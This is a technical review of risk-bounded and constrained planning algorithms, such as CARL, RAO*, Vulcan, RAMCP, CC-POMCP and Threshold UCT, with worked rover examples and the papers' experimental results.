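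The other tolerance, ε, controls how accurate the state values are, and it is harder to check. For any fixed ε, there are problems where the resulting policy is arbitrarily worse than the best one. Inaccurate values also distort L(λ), so the gap is no longer a reliable bound. Known methods rerun the search with smaller values of ε until they can certify the result, and Schmalz and Trevizan say that these methods carry over to CARL with minimal changes. In their experiments they set both tolerances to 0.0001, which they consider usually good enough. The remaining errors mainly affect the cost, because the final system of equations enforces the limits directly, and any policy it returns satisfies them up to the precision of the solver.

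Coordinate search can also get stuck. The paper gives an example with two secondary costs, both limited to 1, and three actions that lead straight to the goal:

- a₀ has a primary cost of 10 and secondary costs of 1 and 1.
- a₁ has a primary cost of 1 and secondary costs of 11 and 0.
- a₂ has a primary cost of 1 and secondary costs of 0 and 11.

Only a₀ is feasible, and no feasible mixture has a lower cost, so the optimal cost is 10. With both multipliers at zero, a₁ and a₂ tie for the lowest penalized cost, and L is 1. Raising the first multiplier lowers the penalized cost of a₂, and raising the second lowers that of a₁. Changing either multiplier alone therefore lowers L, so coordinate search stops at zero.

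CARL can detect this failure, because only at the best prices can a feasible policy cost exactly L(λ). It then switches to the subgradient method, which changes all the prices at once in proportion to the excess costs. With a fixed step of 0.1, starting from zero and keeping prices from going negative, it would proceed as follows:

| Step | λ₁ | λ₂ | Best action | L(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | a₁ (tied with a₂) | 1 |
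| 1 | 1 | 0 | a₂ | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | a₁ | 9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | a₂ | 8.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | a₀ | 10 |

The subgradient method reaches the optimum, although the bound falls at some steps. In practice, CARL uses shrinking step sizes, which ensure convergence but can make it slow. CARL needed to switch from coordinate search to the subgradient method only in some of the one-elevator problems, and the subgradient method did not finish those within 30 minutes. Each elevator passenger adds two limits, so a problem with four passengers has eight Lagrange multipliers to find. Coordinate search always succeeds with a single limit, so its potential to fail with several doesn't matter to a designer who needs only one risk threshold.

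i-dual and CARL need the exact transition probabilities of every action, so a simulator that only produces sample outcomes is not enough. CARL's theory also assumes that the agent can reach the goal with certainty from every state. A robot stuck in a pit cannot do this, so the planner adds an action that ends the run with a penalty, which the user must set for each cost.

These penalties can override the risk threshold without the designer noticing. In the robot example, the pit has a primary cost of 12.5, the value of the lost sample. If the designer sets this cost to M instead, the ledge has an expected cost of 0.2M, while the flat route's stays at 8.5. Once M is above 42.5, the planner keeps to the flat ground under any risk threshold, even 0.2. If the penalty is too low, the agent can give up whenever finishing the mission would have a higher cost than the penalty.

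Penalties on the secondary costs also matter. In the i-dual tests, Trevizan and colleagues gave dead ends a penalty of 1,000 on every cost. In the blocks problem with a limit of 0.10 destroyed blocks, a dead end with probability 0.0001 would use up the limit, so the problem had an unstated risk limit of 1 in 10,000. A designer who wants a risk threshold of 0.1 should define a separate cost that is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, and check that the other penalties do not dominate it.

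The i-dual paper also suggests a method without penalties. The planner first finds the highest probability of reaching the goal within the other limits, then minimises the primary cost among the policies that achieve it. This puts safety strictly first, so the robot would always take the flat route. The method suits missions in which no reward justifies extra risk, but it doesn't let the agent accept risk up to a set threshold to reduce the primary cost.

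Even when everything is set correctly, the limits hold only on average. Trevizan and colleagues note that a hard cap on every run would usually leave no feasible policy, because an agent that may have to retry an action could retry it any number of times.

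## Risk budgets for deterministic plans: RAO* and Vulcan

The policies that i-dual and CARL return may randomise between actions. Some designers rule this out because a plan with a single action for each situation is easier to check, repeat and coordinate among several robots. This restriction lowers the reward somewhat and makes the plan much harder to compute.

Suppose a capsule drops the sample-collecting robot in a crater or on one of two ridges, each with probability one third. Collecting a sample has an expected reward of 10 and a risk of 0.18 in the crater, and an expected reward of 7 and a risk of 0.15 on either ridge. At any site, the robot can also stay put, with no reward and no risk. The limit on the overall risk is 0.1. Since the robot lands at each site with probability one third, collecting a sample in the crater uses 0.06 of the limit and collecting one on a ridge uses 0.05.

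The crater offers the most reward per unit of risk, but working there leaves too little of the risk budget for a ridge, so a plan that includes it has an expected reward of only 3.33. The best deterministic plan skips the crater and works on both ridges, for an expected reward of 4.67. A randomised plan could raise this to 5.2 by always working in the crater and working on one of the ridges with probability 0.8.

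The deterministic version is a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. With three sites, a planner can try all eight combinations, but each extra site doubles the number. Knapsack problems and deterministic planning under a risk limit are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance of either in polynomial time. Khonji (2023) notes in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* that this difficulty arises even with a horizon of two steps, as in this example. Randomising removes the difficulty because the planner can take sites in order of reward per unit of risk and include the last one only some of the time.

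### Sharing a limit among time steps

The idea of treating risk as a resource to be shared out comes from control engineering. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013) describe p-Sulu, a planner for aircraft and spacecraft, and trace the history of the method. They credit András Prékopa with using Boole's inequality to split one risk limit into shares, one for each requirement. Control engineers at first gave every requirement the same share. Ono and Williams let the planner choose the shares, an approach they named risk allocation in 2008.

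Their example is a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at the corner but not on the straight. A good driver therefore takes most of the permitted risk at the corner, keeping a narrow margin there and a wide one on the straight.

p-Sulu assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed errors, so it can convert each share into a safety margin. A share of 0.001 requires a margin of 3.1 standard deviations between the planned path and the wall, and a share of 0.0001 requires 3.7. Without obstacles, choosing the path and the shares together is a convex optimisation problem, which standard solvers handle well. Obstacles require a further search over which side of each to pass.

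The method is only slightly conservative when the permitted risk is small and violations are independent. Ono and colleagues calculate that a plan that uses up a limit of 1% then has a true failure probability of about 0.99%. If no two violations can occur together, the true risk equals the limit. In the worst case, N requirements always fail together, and a plan that uses up a limit of Δ has a true risk of only Δ/N.

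p-Sulu fixes its shares before departure, and during the run a feedback rule corrects deviations from the planned path. A policy that chooses different actions after different outcomes must also divide the risk among those outcomes, as in the landing example. RAO* and Vulcan approach this in very different ways.

### RAO* and the search over beliefs

Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues designed RAO* for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot observe its state directly. In fog, for example, the robot may not know how close it is to the edge of the ledge. The robot keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. RAO* searches over these beliefs instead of states.

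An agent in a POMDP may already have failed without knowing it. The risk from a belief b therefore has two parts:

risk(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ P(o) × risk(b′)

Here r(b) is the probability that the current state is a failure state. The sum covers every possible next observation o, where P(o) is the probability of o if the agent has not failed yet and b′ is the belief after observing o. The factor 1 − r(b) prevents the formula from counting a failed run twice.

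RAO* builds a tree that alternates between the agent's actions and the observations that may follow. It gives each unexpanded belief an estimate that is never below the reward the agent could earn from there. The planner repeatedly selects the plan with the highest estimated reward among those that could still meet the limit, expands it, and updates the estimates. Once the selected plan has no unexpanded parts, its estimated reward is exact, and no other permitted plan can exceed it.

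The second heuristic is a lower bound on future risk, which RAO* uses to discard branches early. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and r(b) is 0.02. An action leads to a clear view with probability 0.7 and to fog with probability 0.3, and the risk after a clear view is at least 0.05. The risk in the fog can then be at most

((0.1 − 0.02)/0.98 − 0.7 × 0.05)/0.3 ≈ 0.155

If the heuristic shows that the risk in the fog is at least 0.2, no plan with this action can meet the limit, and the planner can drop the action without exploring it further. Using a lower bound on the clear branch's risk gives the foggy branch the largest budget it could receive, so this pruning never removes a feasible plan.

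After pruning, the planner still has to divide the risk budget among the remaining branches. If a planner in the landing example gave the crater its share first, it would end up with 3.33 instead of 4.67. An optimal search has to revisit earlier choices as it explores the other branches. According to Ayton and Williams, RAO* may in the worst case have to recompute the best policy whenever it adds new states, and so enumerate every possible policy.

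Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents. A later version, iterative RAO*, plans for self-driving vehicles in traffic. In *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, Huang, Jasour and colleagues (2018) prepare a library of manoeuvres and an initial policy in advance so that the planner can quickly look up suitable sequences as the situation changes.

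Ayton and Williams accept the claim that RAO* finds the optimal deterministic policy, and they measure Vulcan's loss against RAO*'s result. This is not an independent check, because Williams is also an author of the RAO* paper. In *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, Alyassi and Khonji (2023) object that methods of this type scale poorly, because they list every history of actions and observations separately and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

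### Vulcan's limit on each history

Vulcan avoids the problem of dividing the budget by testing each history on its own. It assumes that the agent can observe its state and that failure ends the mission. For a complete history without a failure, let S be the product of the survival probabilities of all its actions. If the robot takes an action with a risk of 0.05 and then one with a risk of 0.04, S is 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912. Ayton and Williams define the sequence execution risk of the history as

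(1 − S)/S

The sequence execution risk of this history is 0.088/0.912, or about 0.096. Histories that end in failure get a value of 0. With a constant limit Δ, a policy is acceptable if every history it can produce has a sequence execution risk of at most Δ, so this history meets a limit of 0.1.

The proof shows that the average of these values over all histories is exactly the policy's risk. Let p be the probability of a particular safe history. Dividing p by S gives the probability that this history would have if the agent survived every action, with the relative odds of the safe outcomes unchanged. In that hypothetical case one of the safe histories must occur, so the values of p/S add up to 1. The average sequence execution risk is therefore

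Σ p × (1 − S)/S = Σ p/S − Σ p = 1 − P(survival)

This is the probability of failure. If no history has a value above Δ, the average can't be above Δ either.

Each test uses only one history, so the best action in a state no longer depends on what the plan does in other branches. The recursive equation for ordinary MDPs therefore applies again once the forbidden histories are removed. Ayton and Williams first use it in an exhaustive algorithm, VulcanFS. With two actions per state, two outcomes per action and five steps, VulcanFS examines on the order of 1,000 histories, whereas there are about 2.1 billion deterministic policies.

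The test can reject good policies because risk left unused in a safe branch cannot be transferred to another, and the resulting loss of reward has no general bound. In the landing example, the sequence execution risk is 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 in the crater and 0.15/0.85 = 0.18 on a ridge. Both exceed 0.1, so Vulcan would leave the robot idle at every site and earn nothing, while the best deterministic plan earns 4.67.

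In return, Vulcan provides stronger safety. The same calculation applies from any later point in the mission, so with a constant limit, the remaining risk never exceeds Δ in any situation that the policy can reach. Vulcan therefore rules out the plan that works on both ridges, which meets the overall limit of 0.1 but exposes a robot that lands on a ridge to a risk of 0.15. A designer who objects to the rover driving on into the rocky tunnel may accept the lost reward for this safety.

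Vulcan also handles risk limits that increase with reward. The designer supplies a risk bounding function Δ(x), which gives the highest acceptable risk for a policy with expected reward x. The function must never decrease and must be concave, meaning that each additional unit of reward justifies at most as much extra risk as the one before. Concavity ensures that the average of the limits for individual histories can't exceed the limit for the average reward, so testing each history separately is still enough to keep the whole policy within its limit.

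Ayton and Williams test each history against the sum of the expected rewards of its actions, rather than the reward the history actually earns. The two have the same average over all histories, but using the actual reward would make Vulcan too cautious. If a good action has a small chance of yielding a worthless sample, the history with that sample has a low reward and so gets a very low limit. That one unlucky outcome could then rule out the action altogether.

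### Search with a time limit

VulcanFS still examines every history, whereas Vulcan uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to concentrate on promising ones. Each simulation runs to the planning horizon. Ordinary MCTS keeps only the simulation's total reward, but Vulcan stores every state visited, because the states' rewards may be slow to recompute.

Vulcan applies the test at the horizon. If the history fails, Vulcan deletes the last action and continues from the state before it. If a state has no actions left, Vulcan also deletes the action that led to it, because taking that action could lead to that state again. It corrects the visit counts after each deletion so that UCT's convergence results still apply to the remaining histories. With enough simulations, the search converges to the policy that VulcanFS would find.

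When time runs out, the best plan so far may include outcomes that no simulation has reached. Vulcan therefore finishes with a cleanup step, which checks all the immediate outcomes of the actions in the plan. If one of them already violates the limit, Vulcan replaces the action with the next best one in that state. It does not reconsider choices higher up the tree, because this could trigger a long series of new evaluations.

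After cleanup, the chance constraint holds for the part of the mission that the search has explored, but there is no guarantee on the risk beyond it. The agent may therefore reach a state from which every continuation would break the limit, unless it has a safe way to stop. UCT tends to explore likely outcomes more deeply, which makes the agent less likely to reach the unfinished parts of the plan but doesn't bound the total risk. Vulcan's only formal guarantee for the whole mission applies to complete plans.

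Short searches can also overstate the reward. In one test, the average expected reward of the returned plans fell as Vulcan got more time, because further simulations exposed violations in plans that had looked good.

### Speed and loss in the tests

Ayton and Williams used two test problems. In the first, a player repeatedly chooses among three gambling machines with uncertain odds and learns from each result. Each play carries a 0.05% to 0.15% risk that the machine fails, which ends the game. The player can also stop at any time and collect 0.25 for each remaining play. In most comparisons, the risk bounding function was 0.002 times the expected reward.

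The exhaustive VulcanFS had the largest reported speed-ups. With six plays, it was 600 times as fast as an integer program for finding the best deterministic policy when both treated every history as a separate state. It was over 50 times as fast as a linear program for randomised policies, even when the linear program could merge identical states. With nine plays, VulcanFS took about 18 minutes, while none of the linear or integer programs finished within two hours. In one minute, Vulcan's tree search came within 0.08% of VulcanFS's reward on average, and it found the same policy in 90% of the runs.

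With up to seven plays, RAO* was about twice as fast as Vulcan. With ten plays and a constant risk limit of 1.25%, RAO* took 3,516 seconds, whereas Vulcan always returned a complete policy within 310 seconds, making it 11.3 times as fast with an average loss of 1.2% in reward. However, the limit was fairly loose. Ten plays on the medium-risk machine have a total failure probability of about 1%, so the limit mainly affected plans that relied heavily on the riskiest machine.

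VulcanFS matched the deterministic optimum with two plays and fell between 2.2% and 3.3% short of it with three to eight. When Ayton and Williams varied how strict the limit was for a game of four plays, the loss averaged 4.45% in the cases where there was any, and exceeded 6% over a few narrow ranges. It tended to shrink as the limit became looser. All three machines are similarly safe, so different branches have little reason to take very different amounts of risk. These losses would therefore be a poor prediction for a problem like the landing example.

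In the largest problem, a vehicle moves over a grid with obstacles and collects samples, which also help it predict where the next good ones are. It chooses among eight directions at each of nine steps, and the model allows four possible sample values after each step, which gives about 3.5 × 10¹³ histories. The vehicle's position becomes more uncertain over time, so the risk of a collision depends on the order of its moves. In the policy Vulcan found within its 180-second limit, the vehicle passed through a narrow gap between two obstacles if earlier samples were good enough, and otherwise turned away.

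Those histories include every possible choice of direction. A single policy fixes the directions, so it leads to at most 4⁹, or about 262,000, different sequences of samples. The hard part is finding a good policy among so many, and Ayton and Williams had no exact optimum to compare with at this size. They also expect Vulcan to do badly on problems with few states, many loops and long horizons, because it would explore the same states again under many histories. The planners for CSSPs suit such problems better.

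### Integer programs and approximation schemes

When the future depends only on the current state and the time, a planner can merge all the histories that lead to the same state. Alyassi and Khonji do this in an integer program that extends the linear program over expected visits. Their program has one flow for costs or rewards and one for each type of risk. Each risk flow shrinks whenever the agent might fail, so it counts only runs without an earlier failure. Binary variables force all the flows to use the same action in each state and time step, so the policy is deterministic.

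The program is exact, but solving it can take exponential time, so Alyassi and Khonji also tested randomised rounding. This method lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, solves the resulting linear program, and uses the fractions as probabilities for drawing one action per state. It repeats the draw until the policy meets every limit. The draws happen during planning, so the policy is still deterministic.

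One test was a robot on a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 cells, where 5% of the cells are risky and a move succeeds with probability 0.8. In the other, a self-driving car shares a three-lane highway with six human drivers. The aim in both is to minimise cost. These are the results for the longest plans:

| Problem | Risk limit | Exact cost (time) | Cost with rounding (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 35 steps | 5% | 42.56 (126 s) | 43.69 (29 s) |
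| Grid, 35 steps | 10% | 40.39 (101 s) | 43.69 (42 s) |
| Highway, 7 steps | 5% | 9.32 (21 s) | 9.76 (3.9 s) |
| Highway, 7 steps | 10% | 8.67 (11 s) | 8.67 (3.4 s) |

The grid has 100 million cells, but the robot can reach only a small fraction of them in 35 steps. The merged graph has 16,206 nodes, while a tree of separate histories would have about 5 × 10³⁶. Merging clearly makes the graph much smaller where the model allows it, but the test is weak evidence about plans that cross the whole grid.

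Rounding was less reliable than the paper suggests. Alyassi and Khonji report that its solutions reached at least 0.94 of the optimum on the grid, but with a 10% risk limit and 35 steps, its cost was 8% above the optimum, a ratio of about 0.92. Its cost on the grid also barely changed when the limit rose from 5% to 10%, so it made little use of the additional risk. One likely reason is that fractional variables connect the cost and risk flows only loosely. In a state that the agent reaches with a probability below one half, the cost flow can follow one action while the risk flow follows another, so the linear program is a poor guide to which risks are worth taking.

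The same paper covers limits on the probability that a total cost, such as fuel, exceeds a budget. The planner includes the cost so far in the state, rounded to a grid of values to keep the number of states manageable. The resulting policy may exceed the budget by a small factor that the user chooses, but the probability of exceeding this larger budget stays within the limit.

Khonji's own paper gives an algorithm with a theoretical guarantee on reward. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the plan. For each state and each rounded level of future reward, it stores the lowest risk at which the agent can earn at least that much. When it reaches the initial state, it picks the highest reward level whose risk is within the limit. The algorithm rounds only rewards, so the policy always meets the risk limit. The policy also earns at least 1 − ε times the reward of the best deterministic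 policy. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε.

This result is consistent with NP-hardness because it concerns near-optimal policies. It also requires that, at any given time, only a small, fixed number of states have possible futures in common. The landing example meets this requirement because the three sites lead to separate outcomes, but a robot on an open grid does not, since it can reach the same cell from many others. Khonji also requires that rewards and costs never be negative. If they can be negative, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP.

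### Hong and Williams's anytime algorithm

Hong and Williams's method works as an anytime algorithm, which means it produces a usable plan early and improves it for as long as it runs. The search for a Lagrange multiplier supplies the first plan, and the enumeration of candidates improves on it.

In the landing example, the best multiplier is about 46.7, and the Lagrangian gives an upper bound of 5.2. Several plans tie for the highest Lagrangian score at this multiplier, but only one of them is feasible. It works only in the crater and earns 3.33. The robot could already use this plan, with a guarantee that no feasible plan earns more than 5.2. To look for a better one, the planner can go through the remaining plans in decreasing order of Lagrangian score. The next plans score 4.67, and one of them, which works on both ridges, is feasible and earns 4.67. A feasible plan's reward never exceeds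 its score, and all the remaining plans score at most 4.67, so the search can stop.

*Risk-bounded Programming using Constrained, Hierarchical, Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hong, 2023) uses a two-stage planner of this kind, ACDC, inside Zeppelin, a larger system for commercial flights. A second component, RHCP, splits the flight into tasks and divides the permitted resources among them, using ACDC's upper and lower bounds for each task. Zeppelin found its first safe plan in a twentieth of the time the best existing method needed, and with a little more computation it came within 1.6% of the optimum. These figures are for the whole system, so some of the gain may come from splitting up the flight rather than from ACDC.

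## Tree search under a cost limit: Threshold UCT

Vulcan tests each history separately, so it can't move unused risk from one branch to another. Threshold UCT (T-UCT), a tree search that Kurečka and colleagues published at the artificial intelligence conference AAAI in April 2025, can do this. It plans under a limit on expected cost, allows randomised policies, and needs only a simulator that returns sample outcomes.

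T-UCT plans online. The agent searches for a fixed time, takes one action, observes the result, and searches again from there with its remaining budget. This avoids computing a complete policy in advance, but the planner must update the budget correctly after every step. Two earlier planners from 2018, CC-POMCP and RAMCP, can update it incorrectly.

### CC-POMCP and its single price

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP for POMDPs with limits on one or more expected costs. It extends POMCP, a version of MCTS that represents the agent's belief by a collection of sampled states.

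Like CARL, CC-POMCP searches for the best Lagrange multiplier λ. CARL solves a complete planning problem at each price, whereas CC-POMCP adjusts the price after every simulation:

1. It starts with a random λ.
2. It runs a simulation down the tree. At each node it picks the action with the highest average reward minus λ times average cost, plus a bonus for rarely tried actions.
3. It looks at the best action at the root. If that action's average cost is above the limit, λ goes up, and if it is below, λ goes down. The change is proportional to the difference.
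4. When time runs out, it collects the root actions whose scores are equal to within sampling error, and randomises among them to bring the expected cost as close to the limit as possible.

Lee and colleagues prove that, as the search continues, each update moves λ in the right direction unless the policy's cost is already close to the limit. They assume that the search tree is rebuilt after each update and that UCT's errors shrink at the usual rate.

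One test was Rocksample, in which a Mars rover must find and collect the good rocks on a grid. On a version with eight rocks and 12,544 states, an offline solver earned a reward of 3.67 after ten minutes of computation, but its expected cost was 1.20, above the limit of 1. CC-POMCP earned 9.36 at a cost of 0.56. It also stayed within the limit on a version with 7.4 million states.

The other large test was the video game Pong, with a cost for moving the paddle away from the centre. With a cost limit of 50, CC-POMCP won about 21 to 3 at an average cost of 49.95. With a limit of 20, it lost about 20 to 2 and still exceeded the limit, at an average cost of 25.36.

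In the paper's published reviews (NeurIPS, 2018), one reviewer objected that penalizing cost in the objective is equivalent to limiting it only if the search finds the optimal policy. A search with limited time may not find it, so the agent is not guaranteed to stay within the limit. The Pong result at the tightest limit supports this objection.

### RAMCP and its linear program

In *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) used a different constraint, under which the agent's total discounted reward may fall below a target τ with probability at most α. They wanted a planner that could stop at any time with a valid bound on its risk.

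RAO* does not provide this, because it uses optimistic estimates of the risk in unexplored branches. In an example by Chatterjee and colleagues with a risk limit of 2/3, stopping RAO* early leaves it with an action whose risk it estimates at 1/4, when the true risk is 3/4.

RAMCP instead counts unexplored branches as failures. It runs an ordinary tree search for reward, and whenever a simulated run reaches the target, it copies that run into a second tree. The bound on the risk at the root starts at 1 and falls as the second tree gains successful runs. When the search ends, RAMCP solves a linear program over this second tree, much like i-dual's program over expected visits. The solution gives a randomised choice of the next action.

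If u is the risk bound at the root after the first search, the probability of missing the target is at most the larger of u and α. This holds after any amount of search. However, the planner has to compute exact probabilities for the second tree, and a short search in a large problem may leave u too close to 1 to be useful.

The experiments also give an idea of how much randomising can help. In a maze with 67,584 states and a risk limit of 0.41, RAMCP's randomised policy earned 1,167 on average, while a version restricted to deterministic choices earned 645. In a smaller maze with a limit of 0.3, the figures were 696 and 107. Both versions had only 0.1 seconds for each decision after the first, so some of the difference may come from incomplete searches.

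For their comparison, Kurečka and colleagues gave RAMCP a limit on expected cost instead. They criticise it for ignoring costs while searching. At the junction in the robot example, such a search would soon simulate mostly the ledge and rarely the flat route. The linear program would then have little information about the route needed to lower the risk. Petr Novotný co-wrote both papers, as well as the one on RAlph, a later extension of RAMCP with learned estimates.

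### Sound and unsound budget updates

Suppose the sample-collecting robot has a risk limit of 0.1 and must first take a road that leads at random to one of two places. With probability 0.5, the robot reaches the same junction as before, where it can take the ledge for a reward of 10 at a risk of 0.2, or the flat route for a reward of 4 at no risk. Otherwise, it reaches a gully, where it earns 6 on average and can't avoid a risk of 0.18.

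The gully contributes 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 to the total risk. This leaves 0.01 for the junction, which the robot reaches half the time, so the risk budget there should be 0.02.

CC-POMCP would keep a budget of 0.1 in both places. Its update subtracts the immediate cost and corrects for discounting and any randomisation between actions, but it does not depend on which outcome occurred. The robot would use the full 0.1 at the junction and would have to accept 0.18 in the gully, for a total risk of 0.14. Kurečka and colleagues give a similar example with a limit of 0.5, in which CC-POMCP has an expected cost of 0.75.

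Lee and colleagues describe a correct update in their text, in which the planner follows the chosen action and the observed outcome down the tree and uses the policy's expected cost from that point as the new budget. But the main loop of their pseudocode leaves out the observed outcome.

RAMCP has a different fault, which is that its budget can grow without justification. In the original algorithm, if the search finds no run that reaches the reward target, RAMCP picks the action with the highest average reward and sets the permitted risk to 1, which leaves it unconstrained for the rest of the mission. Kurečka and colleagues saw the budget of their expected-cost version grow in a similar way, after which the limit effectively no longer constrained the algorithm.

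They state two conditions that rule out these errors:

- The immediate cost plus the discounted new budget, averaged over all outcomes, must not exceed the old budget.
- If the old budget is feasible, the new budget after each outcome must be enough for some policy from there on.

Carrying 0.1 into both branches meets the first condition, since the average is still 0.1, but fails the second, because 0.1 is not enough for the gully. RAMCP can fail the first. Both conditions refer to the planner's estimates, so an update that meets them can still be wrong if the estimates are wrong.

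### A Pareto curve at every node

T-UCT stores a Pareto curve at each node of its tree instead of a single average reward. The curve is made of straight segments, so the planner only needs to store its corners. Each corner pairs an expected cost with the best expected reward at that cost. The junction has corners at (0, 4) and (0.2, 10), and the gully has one corner at (0.18, 6).

To get the curve for the road, T-UCT weights the curves of the possible outcomes by their probabilities, sums them, and adds any immediate cost and reward. Taking the flat route at the junction gives a cost of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 and a reward of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 5. Taking the ledge gives a cost of 0.19 and a reward of 8. The road's curve therefore has corners at (0.09, 5) and (0.19, 8).

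If a state offers several actions, T-UCT pools their corners and removes any that another corner, or a mixture of two others, can match or beat on both cost and reward. If the agent must discount costs or rewards, the planner first multiplies the later ones by the discount factors. It repeats these steps from each new leaf back to the root. Convex hull MCTS (Painter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) used a similar backup for problems with several objectives but no limit. T-UCT's main addition is using the curves to choose actions and divide the budget.

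A new leaf has no outcomes to combine, so T-UCT simulates one run from it with a simple default policy and records the run's cost and reward. It also adds the point (0, 0), which represents a possible outcome with no further cost or reward. Without this point, one unlucky run could make a whole branch look dangerous.

The point (0, 0) makes the planner underestimate the risk of branches it has barely explored. When the search first reaches the gully, the gully appears to have no unavoidable risk, whatever happened in the simulated run. If the search stopped there, T-UCT would reserve nothing for the gully and allow the junction a risk of 0.2. The robot would take the ledge, and its total risk would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.19. Further simulations correct the error as they sample falls in the gully.

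A single λ gives less information than the curve. At the junction, most of CC-POMCP's simulations follow a policy that is too risky or too cautious until λ settles near 30. T-UCT keeps both corners of the curve, so it can calculate the right mixture for any budget.

### Choosing an action

T-UCT uses the same procedure to pick actions during the search and in the real environment. It compares the corners of the current state's curve with the remaining budget:

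- If every corner costs more than the budget, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost.
- If no corner costs more than the budget, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.
- Otherwise it finds the nearest corners on either side of the budget and mixes their actions so that the expected cost equals the budget.

If the lower corner has cost c₁ and the upper one c₂, the action for the upper corner gets probability (Δ − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁). At the junction with a budget of 0.02, this is 0.02/0.2, so the robot takes the ledge with probability 0.1 and the flat route with probability 0.9. When both corners belong to the same action, as with the road, the robot takes that action and leaves any mixing for later.

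During the search, T-UCT temporarily improves the corners of actions that it has seldom tried. It subtracts a bonus from their costs and adds it to their rewards. For action a after history h, the bonus is

C × α(h) × √( log N(h) / (N(h,a) + 1) )

N(h) is the number of times the search has visited h, and N(h,a) is the number of times it chose action a there. C is a constant. α(h) is the difference between the highest and lowest values achievable after h, and it adjusts the bonus to the scale of the problem. T-UCT turns the bonus off when it chooses a real action.

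T-UCT also updates the budget as it moves down the tree. When a simulation reaches the junction, for example, it continues with the budget the robot would have there. The search therefore concentrates on policies that stay within the budget, whereas RAMCP enforces the budget only in the linear program at the end.

### Updating the budget

After the agent acts, T-UCT first adjusts the budget for any randomisation. If the agent chose randomly between two actions, the new budget is the cost of the corner for the chosen action, as in the earlier coin-toss example at the junction.

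T-UCT then updates the budget based on the outcome. Usually the budget lies within the range of the chosen action's curve. The planner finds the point on the curve at that cost and traces it back to the points on the outcomes' curves that produced it. The cost at each of those points becomes the new budget for that outcome. For the road with a limit of 0.1, the new budget is 0.02 at the junction and 0.18 in the gully, with an expected reward of 5.3.

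The other two cases apply when the budget is outside the curve's range. The table shows all three cases for the road, whose curve runs from a cost of 0.09 to 0.19. The calculations assume no discounting and a maximum possible cost of 1.

| Budget before the road | Case | Budget at the junction | Budget in the gully | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Within the range | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
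| 0.25 | Surplus | 0.259 | 0.241 | 0.25 |
| 0.08 | Infeasible | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

With a budget of 0.25, the robot can follow the most rewarding policy the planner has found and have 0.06 left over. T-UCT divides this surplus among the outcomes rather than discarding it, because its cost estimates may be too low and the robot may need the extra budget later. Each outcome's share depends on how far its predicted cost is below the maximum possible cost.

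With a budget of 0.08, even the safest policy exceeds the limit by 0.01. T-UCT divides this excess by the probability of the outcome that occurred and subtracts the result from that outcome's least cost. Both budgets in the table are therefore 0.02 lower than the least cost in their branch. A risk can't be negative, but a negative budget makes the robot take the flat route at the junction. The robot keeps choosing the safest known action unless further search finds a policy that fits the budget.

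If the tree does not yet contain the outcome that occurred, T-UCT can only subtract the immediate cost and divide by the discount factor. This update has the same error as CC-POMCP's, which is another reason T-UCT needs enough simulations.

When the curves are accurate, dividing the budget this way recovers reward that Vulcan loses. In the earlier landing example, T-UCT could allow a risk of 0.18 in the crater, 0.12 on one ridge and none on the other, which gives the best randomised plan.

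### What the theorem guarantees

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if a feasible policy exists, then for every ε > 0 there is some number n such that T-UCT with n simulations per decision has an expected cost of at most Δ + ε. The proof has four steps:

1. Because of the exploration bonus, an endless search would try every action in every history infinitely often. With enough simulations, the estimated transition probabilities are therefore very likely to be accurate.
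2. If they are accurate, the two conditions on the budget update also hold in the real environment, up to a small error.
3. Working backwards from the last step of the mission, the errors add at most ε/2 to the expected cost.
4. There remains a small probability that some estimates are poor. The total cost of a mission is bounded, so with enough simulations this adds at most another ε/2.

The proof gives no value for n, but it relies on the search visiting every possible history many times, and the number of times the search tries an unattractive action grows only with about the logarithm of the number of visits to the node. Ignoring constants, after a million simulations an unattractive action at the root has about 14 visits, and a second unattractive action below it has two or three. The experiments run missions of up to 200 steps with about a thousand simulations per decision or fewer,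 so they come nowhere near meeting the proof's conditions.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about reward. A planner that always took the action with the least expected cost would meet the same guarantee, even if it never earned any reward. For its own type of constraint, RAMCP has a convergence theorem that guarantees its expected reward approaches the optimum as search time grows. The evidence that T-UCT earns good rewards comes from experiments.

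### Experiments in gridworlds and Manhattan

The tests used three tasks. In Avoid, a robot collects gold in a maze with traps. Stepping on a trap destroys the robot with a fixed probability, at a cost of 1. In SoftAvoid, the robot always survives, but stepping on a trap always incurs a small cost. Both tasks use small maps (6 × 6 cells, about 10³ states) and large maps (25 × 25 cells, 50 pieces of gold, about 10¹⁷ states).

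The third task is a model of midtown Manhattan with 250 junctions and about 10²¹ states. Maintenance requests come in periodically from eight places on the map, and a vehicle can accept or decline each one. It earns a reward of 1 for each job, even if it arrives late. Travel times are random and come from Uber data.

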